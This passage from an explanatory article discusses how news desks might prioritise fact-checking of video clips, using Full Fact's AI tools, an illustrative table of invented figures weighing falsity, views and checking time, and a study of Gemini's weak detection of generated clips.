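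The clearest figures on scale are for text. More than 40 organisations in 30 countries have used Full Fact's AI tools. During the 2024 British election campaign, the tools analysed 142,909 articles, transcripts and social media posts, while Full Fact reached about 217 verdicts, or one for roughly every 660 items. Some of those verdicts may have come from the charity's own monitoring, which took more than 450 hours. Finding a checkable claim in a transcript is also easier than working out where someone filmed a fire.

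Ranking video clips only by a detector's score would put some in the wrong order. A news desk might do better to rank them by how many misleading views it could prevent per hour of work. It could estimate this by multiplying the chance that a clip is false by its likely views, then dividing by the time needed to check it. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Clip | Chance that it is false | Expected further views | Time to check | Misleading views per hour of checking |
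|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old fire with a new caption | 90% | 50,000 | 10 minutes | 270,000 |
| Apparent missile strike | 20% | 1,000,000 | 2 hours | 100,000 |
| Unfamiliar street battle | 60% | 300,000 | 5 hours | 36,000 |

The street battle would come second if the clips were ranked only by their chance of being false. Taking views and time into account puts the missile strike ahead of it, even though the missile clip is probably genuine. The calculation is optimistic because a fact-check doesn't reach everyone who would have seen the clip. It also leaves out the value of confirming that a genuine video is real. An editor might reasonably check the street battle first if people's safety depended on the answer.

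No published study appears to measure how much time a combined system saves when it checks news video. A useful trial would give similar clips to two groups of analysts, one with the software and one without, and measure both their mistakes and the time they took, including time spent on false alarms.

A human reviewer won't necessarily catch what the software misses. Liang and colleagues gave Google's Gemini the generated crisis clips that had fooled all their human reviewers, along with real ones, and it was right only about 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. An analyst who only rewatches a clip after a low score may therefore repeat the software's mistake. Searching for the street shown in the clip or calling the uploader could reveal the mistake.
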